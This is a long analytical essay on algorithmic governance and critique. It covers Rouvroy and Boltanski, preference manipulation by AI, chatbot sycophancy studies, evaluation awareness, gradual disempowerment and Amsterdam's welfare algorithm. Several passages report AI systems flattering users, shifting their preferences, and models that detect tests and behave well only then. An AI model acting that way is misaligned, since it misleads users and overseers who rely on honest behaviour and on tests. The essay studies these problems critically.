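Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, fears that data mining is closing the gap on which Boltanski relies. She calls its way of producing knowledge "data behaviourism", which means predicting what people will want or do from data about them, without considering their motives or their own accounts of themselves. She calls government on this basis "algorithmic governmentality", and counts insurers, employers and search engines among those who govern. She asks what people stop doing when they rely on these predictions, and leaves aside whether the predictions are accurate. She gives three reasons for thinking that people lose the ability to criticise.

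The first is that data mining blurs the distinction between constructed reality and the world. Traditional statisticians had to choose categories and usually had a hypothesis to test, so others could dispute both. Data miners can start with a huge number of records and look for correlations without a hypothesis. The resulting profiles seem to have been in the data all along. If the official picture appears to be the world itself, nobody can check it against the world.

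This is a claim about appearances, as Rouvroy partly recognises. She notes that people design, train and supervise the algorithms. In Rouvroy and Stiegler (2016), *The Digital Regime of Truth*, a transcript of her 2014 talk and a discussion with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, she describes the skilled work of cleaning data, which strips them of their context. Anyone who knows about this work can ask who did it and what they threw away. Kingsmith (2026), in *From rule of law to rule of algorithm*, updates the worry by arguing that earlier systems classified and ranked citizens, whereas generative AI constructs the informational environment in which they act. That would make the official picture harder to check for anyone who learns about distant events through such a system. It would make less difference to the applicant in the hostel, who can see for herself where she is living.

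Rouvroy's second reason is that the system acts before any test or trial can take place. Scientists and courts need time to examine a claim, and the delay gives others a chance to object. A profiling system uses whatever happens next as new data to refine its model, whether or not the prediction was right. In her view, engineers check only that such systems operate as intended. She denies that this is true validation, which "presupposes some external point from which the evaluation is performed".

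The difficulty is greater when the system stops the event it predicted. Rouvroy distinguishes prevention, which acts on the causes of an event, from pre-emption, which rearranges people's surroundings so that the event cannot happen. A law against dodging fares leaves a passenger free to break it and to argue about it in court, where a judge may have to interpret it. Suppose instead that a station barrier opens only for passengers whom a program classifies as likely to pay. No offence is then committed, so there is no trial in which a judge could interpret the law.

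Rouvroy adds that nobody will be able to tell what proportion of the people such systems flag are harmless, but this is too strong. A housing office that turns away applicants because a program predicts rent arrears will not normally learn which of them would have paid. It could find out the proportion by giving tenancies to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse and counting how many pay. The obstacle is that the office may not want to know, and an applicant cannot run the experiment herself.

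Her third reason is that the system deals with profiles and never addresses the person. It combines fragments of many lives, such as purchases and locations, into patterns. A court, by contrast, calls on people to account for what they did. Rouvroy regards the fully rational, independent individual as a useful fiction, not something the law discovers. But she thinks people become subjects partly by having to speak for themselves, and that profiling removes the occasion to do so.

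In the 2014 talk, Rouvroy imagines insurers who search online forums for signs that life insurance applicants are victims of domestic violence, then charge them more or refuse to cover them. The insurers might be right about the risk, but they would never have asked the victims anything. Rouvroy objects that a society ought to share such a risk. She therefore has a standard by which to condemn the practice, and a victim would presumably find one too. But a victim who never learns why the insurer refused her has no occasion to use it.

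Rouvroy also thinks an outside remains. She says that resistance must come from there, and looks for it in courts, legislatures, theatres and laboratories, where people can still make norms visible and argue about them. She defends law partly because it is slow and often ineffective, since the delays leave room for challenge. She has much less faith in tools that make algorithms transparent, which she thinks keep people inside the system's version of reality. In *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, a 2020 interview in Green European Journal, she calls for turning away from endless optimisation and back to reality, which would be pointless advice if people could no longer tell the two apart.

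By 2014 Rouvroy had also listed things that cannot be digitised, among them the abandoned projects of the past, the undecided future, and pity. Stiegler replied that everything can be digitised, but not everything can be reduced to calculation. He described law as a promise about how people want the world to be, which no quantity of facts about the world can replace. Rouvroy agreed that law cannot be reduced to fact. Likewise, in the housing example, complete data on every applicant's wait would not settle which waits matter most.

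Warnsholdt (2021), in *Wie ist Geschichte a priori möglich?* ("How is history a priori possible?"), offers a historical reply. Modern criticism assumes an open future, because there is little point in objecting to the present unless it can change, and prediction seems to close that future. Warnsholdt answers that the future is not fixed, and that criticism began long before the Enlightenment and has been tied to very different ideas of the person. This counts against any claim that criticism has become impossible, but it is little help to someone whom a program has rejected.

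Rouvroy's argument also covers less ground than the numbered one. In an abstract for a talk in November 2013, reposted by O'Farrell in *Antoinette Rouvroy*, she says that algorithmic personalisation replaces every outside scale or benchmark with norms that arise within the system and change in real time. She contrasts profiling with benchmarking, which requires people to agree on how to measure something before they can compare results. She considers benchmarking a good match for due process. Her reasons hardly apply to a council that publishes a target for mean waiting time, because residents can read and dispute that norm. They apply to an office that sorts applicants by constantly changing profiles, but this is only one way an order can rest on performance.

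### Evidence, wants and exits

The epistemic reading would be true only if the system held all the relevant evidence and either kept it from the people it affects or presented it in a form they could not understand, and if nobody else could collect evidence independently. Lyotard's loop describes how an institution might approach that position. Suppose the council adopts policy A and publishes only the mean wait. Residents then cannot distinguish policy A from a policy under which everybody waits 63.5 days, although nobody waits that long under policy A. They still have an idea of fairness, but they lack the information about individual waits that they need to apply it. They could recover much of that information by asking 50 applicants how long they waited.

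The problem is more serious when the officials do not have the reasons either. *The Chancellor Trap* describes an official who has to explain why the government refused someone a loan and can only point to the system's recommendation. The paper objects that this erodes the practice of giving reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls considered central to liberal legitimacy. The objection is a good one, and it judges the system by a standard that did not come from the system. The person who was refused can still say she was owed an explanation, even if she cannot find out why she was refused.

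Boltanski thinks that even critics with their own evidence are at a disadvantage. To be heard, counter-experts have to adopt the official tests and descriptions, and he says they invariably lose. This is plausible for a tenants' group that must argue in terms of mean waiting times because the council will discuss nothing else. But "invariably" is hard to reconcile with his own account of how the experience of homosexuals changed the categories of the law.

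The psychological reading is the most demanding, because the system would have to change what nearly everyone wants and remove the particular wants that might have led them to object. Boltanski, Rennes and Susen (2014) discuss a mild version in *The Fragility of Reality*. Boltanski describes someone who takes a job she disapproves of because she needs the money, and who decides after a few years that it has its interesting side. He thinks, as Marcuse did, that people become "one-dimensional" to lead coherent lives, since nobody can live in permanent contradiction. He is reluctant to call this an illusion, because people construct good reasons for seeing things as they do. The worker may even be right, since she now knows the job much better. A changed preference therefore does not by itself show that someone has lost the ability to judge.

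Rouvroy rejects the psychological reading for the systems she describes. She says they do not aim to produce docile people and may even reduce the pressure to conform, because people cannot adjust their behaviour to norms they cannot see. Shoshana Zuboff, whom Warnsholdt compares with Rouvroy, believes that the large technology companies do produce conformity and shape behaviour in order to predict it. Only evidence on how preferences change could settle this factual disagreement. The extreme form of the reading undermines itself, though, because a critic who lives inside the order and says that it has formed everybody's wants must have kept at least one want of her own.

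The practical reading requires that people have no rival system to choose, no means of leaving and no power to replace the people in charge. Boltanski describes a style of government that makes people think these conditions hold. Its leaders justify themselves mainly by their effectiveness, and explain their decisions by listing constraints that leave no alternative. Economic crises help them by making the constraints look like forces of nature. Rankings help them too. Once funding depends on a ranking, organisations change themselves to rise in it, for instance by outsourcing part of their work. The experts' categories then describe the world more accurately because the world has changed to fit them. Boltanski is far more suspicious of benchmarking than Rouvroy is. Both could be right, since a town may agree openly on a measure and find ten years later that all its institutions have been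 reorganised to improve its score.

But people with no alternative to a system can still have a standard for judging it. A prisoner can judge a prison, often very well. An applicant with nowhere else to go can see that policy A is unfair to her even if she cannot make the council reconsider. Rival councils would not necessarily help her either. If the next council also competes on mean wait, she could move there and still be among the 10 per cent who wait longest.

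## How a system can change the people who judge it

An applicant who now sees that policy A is unfair may later stop seeing it. After years of long waits, she may come to think they are normal. She may lose every source of information except the council, or her town may no longer depend on her for anything. These three possibilities correspond to the psychological, epistemic and practical readings of the claim that no outside standpoint remains. Researchers now have some evidence about each.

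### Adaptive preferences

The social theorist Jon Elster took the title of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. People stop wanting what they cannot have, through a process they neither choose nor notice. This differs from deliberately training oneself to want less, and from learning. Someone who moves to the country and learns that she likes it will probably stay when a flat in the city becomes available. If her liking for the country only made up for being stuck there, it will probably disappear once she can leave. Boltanski's worker takes a job she disapproves of and later finds it interesting. One could test her new preference in the same way, by offering her a job she would once have preferred.

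The economist Amartya Sen saw that adaptation makes satisfaction a poor guide to welfare. People in lasting poverty often come to want only what seems attainable, so they may report being fairly content with very little. Sen therefore wanted to judge a society by what its members are able to do and be, as well as by how satisfied they are. But somebody has to decide which contented people have adapted and which have good reasons for living as they do, and even a well-meaning official can easily get this wrong.

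A system can change the standard people judge it by without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a housing council scores satisfaction as the wait an applicant expected minus the wait she got. Applicants expect 50 days and wait 60, so the score is −10. The wait then worsens to 80 days, but applicants have heard so many complaints that they now expect 90, and the score is +10. The council can announce that satisfaction has risen by 20 points in a year when everyone waited 20 days longer. The score rose because the expected wait grew by 40 days and the actual wait by only 20.

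| Expectation used for scoring | 60-day wait | 80-day wait | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever applicants expect at the time | −10 | +10 | 80 days |
| 50 days throughout | −10 | −30 | 60 days |
| 90 days throughout | +30 | +10 | 60 days |

If the expectation is held fixed, the shorter wait rates better, whichever expectation the council picks. Lyotard feared that administrators would shape people's aspirations to fit their decisions, as he thought Luhmann recommended, but in this council the same thing can happen without anyone planning it. If the council promotes managers for raising the score, managers who warn applicants to expect the worst will do well.

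### Which preferences should count

Days of waiting are easy to count, so anyone with the old figures can see what happened. The problem is harder when people disagree with their earlier selves about what is good. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts a standard model of decision-making to study it. In the standard model, a program takes an action *a*, which turns one state of the world, *s*, into another, *s′*, and a fixed function *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores the step. The program tries to maximize the total score. The paper makes the score also depend on θ, which is everything about a person that affects how she evaluates the step, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The program's actions can change θ, so somebody has to decide which θ to use before adding up the scores.

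Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best under every θ the person could come to have. The housing example is unambiguous, because applicants who expect 50 days and applicants who expect 90 would both rather wait 60 than 80. Scoring each moment by the preferences people hold at that moment still favours the longer wait. Carroll and colleagues note that this objective can miss the right answer even when that answer is best under every θ the person could have.

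Their main example is ambiguous. A program decides whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would now score each showing at −100, but the first would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. A program that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them loses 100 points in the first round, recovers them in the second and is ahead from the third, so it will always convert him if it plans for more than two rounds. Recommender systems that learn from clicks resemble this program, since a click records what the user wanted at that moment.

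Using Bob's original preferences throughout would protect him. But if he already believed in conspiracies when the program first learned his preferences, the same rule would make it steer him back to those beliefs whenever he began to doubt them. Original preferences can also be a poor guide to a person's later welfare. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A program that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one. Using the preferences a person ends up with is worse, because the program could then do anything to him, provided it turned him into someone who approved.

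Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. One looks only a single step ahead, which removes the reward for slow manipulation but not for clickbait, which pays at once and costs the user's trust later. Another scores actions by the preferences people would have developed without the program, and so gives up on helping them to develop better ones. The most cautious objective allows a policy π only if every θ the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

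EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing; θ) for every θ,

where EU is the expected total score. If doing nothing means leaving the wait at 60 days, the council's change fails this test twice, with −30 against −10 for applicants who expect 50 days and +10 against +30 for those who expect 90. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. The paper concludes that each of the eight objectives either invites unwanted influence or holds the program back too much.

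The paper also points out that the mathematics may not settle which influence is legitimate, since the same numbers can describe a case where the influence looks desirable. Bob's scores would also fit a boy who hates piano lessons and grows up to love playing. The psychological reading is partly right, because when a system has changed people's preferences, their approval cannot show that the change was good. Yet most people can tell the piano case from the conspiracy case without a formula, and Carroll and colleagues take some comfort that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

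### What chatbot users reward

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring by final preferences, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. An answer can therefore score well by being right or by pleasing the rater. Researchers call the tendency to flatter and agree with users sycophancy.

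In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, automated tests looked good and the small number of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, which Simon Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term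 feedback".

This is a clear case of a score rising while the thing people cared about got worse. It is weak evidence that the system changed what anyone wanted, since people enjoyed agreement long before chatbots and the update lasted only a few days. The testers had also noticed something the ratings didn't show. OpenAI has since promised to let judgements like theirs block a launch even when the numbers look good.

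Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends than those with the disapproving one. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

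Participants often described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so some of them had mistaken their own view, repeated back to them, for an outside opinion. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments cannot show how much approval alone influences people, because every participant received either approval or disapproval.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include people who received no advice, and their results are more reassuring. They asked 1,500 participants to make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, which gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Those who leaned opposite ways ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard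 deviations, when they should have ended up further apart if sycophancy entrenched their views. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen. A chatbot told to be even more sycophantic brought people together less, but it did not drive them apart compared with no advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users expect some flattery and discount it, much as they would a salesman's. Users of the extra-sycophantic version also found it less useful and less enjoyable. The two sets of results are compatible, because an agreeable adviser can be better than none and still worse than one who disagrees when it matters. The tasks also differ, since most people have less pride at stake in a stock-market forecast than in a quarrel with a sister.

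Users' ratings favour agreement only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot, and another 198 use the same versions for feedback on emails. When a simulated user kept pressing wrong answers, the version instructed to put accuracy first was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent and the most sycophantic version 9 per cent. Participants nevertheless found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying, though they rated the most sycophantic version no higher than the ordinary one. A company that trains on ratings therefore has a reason not to make its chatbot blunter, but perhaps no reason to make it more sycophantic. In the policy discussions, the four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions.

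All these participants used a chatbot only briefly, but Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot during that time. People with the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group was (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Friends offer an outside judgement of one's conduct, so this is a small move in the direction the psychological reading predicts. But the sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and showed no measurable loss of intellectual humility. In a separate experiment, 500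 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, and the rest chose the neutral or challenging one.

Laboratory studies cannot show how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week of December 2025. It looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace users' value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead users to act against their own values. About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, occurring in roughly 8 per cent of them.

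Sharma and colleagues also used a separate collection of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. When there were signs that harm had actually happened, ratings varied with the type of harm. Users who had sent a message Claude wrote for them and regretted it tended to give low ratings, while users who had adopted a false belief gave higher ratings than average. This is the best evidence in these studies for the psychological reading, because users who do not know they are wrong cannot mark the chatbot down for misleading them.

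The study is also evidence that the extreme case is rare. The researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in about one conversation in 2,100. They think this is probably an underestimate, since they saw each conversation alone and people may realise a mistake years later or never. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, about 95 per cent of conversations would show no such effect. Friends and relatives who do not share a user's delusion can also notice it when the user does not.

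### Records and tests

Sharma and colleagues needed Anthropic's records to measure harm in ordinary use, and they used Anthropic's models to rate the conversations. More than 95 per cent of these ratings came within one level of severity of human ratings, but on a four-level scale this leaves room for a good deal of disagreement. They published their instructions to the models so that others could repeat the work, but an outsider would need the company's permission to use the same conversations.

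Outside evaluators are sometimes allowed to see evidence that they cannot publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers have to take much of the case on trust, but they know this. The claimants in Lyotard's loop were worse off, because nobody told them what the office had left out.

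Outsiders can run their own tests instead of relying on a company's records. A test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it does elsewhere, and AI developers have reported signs that some models can detect when they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *b* of ordinary cases, detects a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well when it detects one. The tester will then observe misbehaviour in a share *b*(1 − *r*) of tests. An observed rate of 2 per cent could come from a model that misbehaves 2 per cent of the time and never detects a test, or from one that misbehaves 40 per cent of the time and detects 95 per cent of tests. The tester cannot distinguish these two models by running more tests of the same kind.

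A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would, so signs of recognition do not prove deception. They do mean that good test results need support from observations of ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted, and researchers discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Anyone may test a car this way, but the comparable evidence for a chatbot is the record of private conversations, which the company holds and has good reasons not to release.

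More capable models are harder to test even when they behave naturally. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take people. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Better models have to be tested on longer tasks, and someone has to spend days on each one to provide the comparison. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities METR cares about had become harder to measure.

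People do not yet have to rely on AI to judge AI, which would bring them close to the closed circle that the epistemic reading describes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They may well improve at both tasks, but in late 2026 deciding what to measure still required people.

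### Whether institutions need people

A bus driver who thinks a timetable is dangerous can refuse to drive it, and if enough drivers refuse, the town has to change it. If the town replaces the drivers with driverless buses, it can keep the timetable. The drivers can judge its safety as well as before, but they can no longer make anyone act on their judgement.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, applies this thought to society as a whole. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and companies need them as workers and customers. Institutions take people's wishes into account partly because people could withhold these contributions. If AI does more of the work, institutions need people less and can neglect them with fewer consequences. An institution that keeps people in important roles may lose out to competitors that replace them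 with AI, so each has a reason to do the same even if all would prefer that nobody did. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state this way, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine.

Sharma and colleagues add an intermediate stage in which people who work alone compete with people who use AI assistants. If the assisted workers win because they are faster, but leave their value judgements to the assistant, important work could drift away from what anyone values while people still appear to be doing it.

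*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues, and a related scenario, for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment might interrupt that progress by reducing demand or angering voters. Kinniment and colleagues report that AI was still improving rapidly in November 2026, so the assumption has held up so far, but it has not yet been tested under the conditions that the scenario predicts.

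Institutions also serve people they do not need. In many countries, pensioners and severely disabled people contribute little labour but receive public money because voters and the law require it. Norway's large oil and gas income makes its government less dependent on taxing its citizens, yet the country remains a democracy. Defenders of the argument can reply that votes and laws take effect only while officials, police and soldiers carry them out, and that AI might take those jobs too. This is a serious reply, but it places the danger at a later stage, when a government could ignore an election and still have its orders obeyed.

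Kulveit and colleagues warn of a general loss of human influence that could happen, but nobody has yet measured one. Researchers could look for such a loss before it was complete by tracking how much of a government's revenue still comes from people's wages and spending, and how many people would have to cooperate for the government to carry out an order that most citizens opposed.

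## Criticising a system by its own standards

Few people live under a system that has changed their wants, hidden the evidence and ended their influence all at once. Most can still criticise it from within, by holding it to its own standards or those their society already accepts. For example, the managers of a district nursing service might promise that a nurse will reach every patient within a day. If nurses often arrive on the second day, a patient can object that the service misses its own target. If they arrive on time but leave before dressing her wound properly, she can object that meeting the target doesn't achieve its purpose. If they arrive on time and heal the wound, but the service reads patients' private messages to learn who is getting worse, she can object that the way it pursues its purpose conflicts with privacy, to which her society is also committed.

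| Criticism | Evidence it needs | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| The system misses its target | Results that the managers do not control | The system meets the target |
| The target departs from its purpose | A purpose people acknowledge, and cases where good scores go with bad outcomes | The target follows the purpose closely, or nobody acknowledges any purpose beyond it |
| The purpose conflicts with other commitments | Laws, promises or habits that show the society holds the commitment, and signs that the system violates it | The society gives up the commitment, or openly decides that the purpose matters more |

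People can therefore question an order from within, even one justified only by its performance, as long as they can find one of these gaps.

### Missed targets

Developers who sell software for making decisions about people usually promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) judge them by those promises in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight for close study, among them a tool that helps American judges decide whom to release before trial.

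Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to each of the eight tools. A good prediction may lead to a bad decision. The quantity predicted may be a poor stand-in for what matters, and the training data may not match the people the tool later assesses. Many social outcomes are hard to predict at all. Error rates differ between groups, people learn to game the system, and giving people a real chance to contest decisions would use up much of the promised saving. Wang and colleagues found concrete or partial evidence for all 56 combinations of tool and objection.

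Another of their examples shows how damaging a simple check can be. In 2017 the American company Epic released a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic claimed that, given one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not, the tool would rank the first as higher risk between 76% and 83% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. After hundreds of hospitals had adopted the tool, a 2021 study put the figure at 63%. That gap would worry a hospital manager whatever their opinion of technocracy. Epic later stopped selling that version.

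Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out structural objections, such as the view that the whole criminal justice system needs an overhaul. An official who buys a risk tool can reply that overhauling the courts is beyond her power, but she cannot say that about the tool's accuracy. They conclude that developers should have to show that a tool is harmless before anyone uses it. Their draft of February 2023 called such systems "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 version says, in effect, that they fail on their own terms. The later, narrower claim fits the evidence better. Much of the partial evidence comes from similar systems or from the paper's own analysis, because companies publish so little, and a more accurate model or a cheaper way of hearing appeals would weaken some of the objections.

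Accuracy can also mislead when a prediction affects what happens next. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* gives the example of unemployment, where a seemingly accurate prediction of high risk can fulfil itself. Suppose an employment office predicts that 100 jobseekers will stay out of work and therefore refuses them training. If 80 of them stay out of work, the office can report that it was right 80 per cent of the time. But if only 50 would have stayed out of work with the training, refusing it caused 30 of the outcomes that the office counts as correct predictions. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) accordingly recommends that developers pay more attention to the effects of intervening and less to isolated prediction tasks. A critic of the office needs evidence of what would have happened to the jobseekers under a different decision, which the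 accuracy figure does not provide.

### When a better score makes things worse

A tool can also predict its target perfectly and still fail the people it is meant to help. Wang and colleagues cite ImpactPro, a program that chooses patients for extra medical help by predicting what their care will cost. People who have trouble getting care have lower costs than equally sick people who get it easily, so even if the program predicted costs perfectly, some help would go to the wrong patients.

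*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when pursuing an incomplete measure necessarily leads to a bad outcome. In its model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, but her robot's objective includes only some of them. Her utility *U* rises with every attribute. A constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, limits the possible states of the world *s*, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another.

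Suppose the nursing service divides ten units of staff time between speed, *x*, and care, *y*. The true value of its work is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of time spent on either adds less value than the one before. Managers measure only speed, so their proxy for this value is √*x*.

| Speed | Care | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
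| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

From an even split, optimising speed alone raises the proxy from 2.24 to 3.16 and lowers the true value from 4.47 to 3.16. The top row shows why sensible managers might trust the proxy. If the service starts out slow, the first four units they move to speed raise both the proxy and the true value. By the time further moves raise the proxy but lower the true value, the managers have good reason to trust the proxy.

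Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general and more severe result under two conditions. One is that for every level of utility *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u*,

{*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*},

is compact. Roughly, this means that anyone who pushes the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. The other is that at least one attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough. A robot that goes on optimising any fixed, incomplete objective will then eventually drive utility below whatever level one cares to name. In the nursing example the damage stops at 3.16, because care cannot fall below zero.

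Revising the objective at regular intervals can help, though not with every robot. A robot that destroys something valuable for a tiny gain can do unlimited harm before the first review, so the only safe course is to switch it off at once. Revision guarantees improvement when the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices other things only to advance its objective, and when people add to the objective whatever they currently value most relative to the resources it takes. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with the time between reviews, and it must not hinder revision.

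At the top row of the table, a little more speed is worth three times as much as a little more care, so managers should pursue speed. At five units each, a little more of either is worth the same, and managers should stop. If the service moves one unit between reviews, they have the chance to stop there. If it moves all nine before a review, the true value drops from 4.00 to 3.16. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among works that propose limiting how hard a system optimises. Stopping at five units would be enough here, but managers who measure only speed cannot tell from their figures when to stop.

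The theorem gives a critic reason to distrust any fixed and incomplete target before harm appears, but it does not show which of the things the target omits will get worse. The model also assumes a single person who knows her own utility and can see the whole state of the world, whereas a public first has to discover that care is getting worse and then agree on how much that matters. Nurses who see wounds reopen can provide the evidence. But if the managers declare that speed was always the purpose, and nobody contradicts them, reopened wounds no longer count against the service by any standard it accepts.

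### Conflicts with other commitments

A critic can then turn to standards the society holds for other reasons. *Do AI Systems Have Politics?* (Tafani, 2024) argues that predictive optimisation is incompatible with liberalism and the rule of law because it sorts people into statistical classes instead of treating them as able to decide for themselves, monitors them all as suspects, and leaves them unable to foresee which rule an official will apply to them. Tafani wants governments to ban it.

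Wang and colleagues illustrate the last of these points well with an invented state, West Dakota, which abolishes the minimum driving age and instead predicts each applicant's risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first, but families can no longer tell when a teenager will be eligible to drive. An age limit also sorts people, and does it crudely, but everyone knows in advance when they will turn 16, so sorting cannot be the whole objection. The complaint about unpredictable eligibility would still apply even if the risk predictions were excellent. Tafani weakens her case by tying it to the claim that these systems do not work at all, since a ban based on that claim would lose its justification whenever one of them did work.

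Criticising a system by its society's own standards also requires evidence that the society means what it professes. If West Dakota lets insurers set premiums by a secret formula and nobody minds, a defender of the driving test can reasonably question how committed its people are to knowing the rules.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair algorithm for checking welfare applications attracted all three kinds of criticism. The Dutch national government had already wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to draw up risk profiles, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021.

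The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how the city began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. At that time, caseworkers flagged suspicious applications, and investigators could then demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases, and it expected to save €2.4 million a year.

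Amsterdam's data scientists chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. They gave it 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports' account of an audit it carried out with the city's help, points to a weakness in the training data. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in ordinary practice.

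The city also had to decide what would count as fair. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
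| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

Officials chose the second measure because needless investigations hurt people, and they wanted every group to bear an equal share of that harm. When groups differ in how many of their applications deserve investigation, a model that becomes fairer on one of these measures tends to become less fair on another. As in the choice between two housing policies, the city could not determine from the figures which measure to use.

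The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

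To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much weight cases had in the training data. Among files that had deserved investigation, they gave those of non-Western applicants less weight and those of Western applicants more. They did the reverse among files that had not deserved it. The gap on the city's chosen measure almost disappeared, but the gap on the last measure in the table grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, a group the city had not considered.

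Officials were now confident enough to promise publicly that Smart Check would treat groups more equally than the existing method did, judge applications better than staff, and spare people unnecessary investigations. They made these claims in *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government list of public algorithms.

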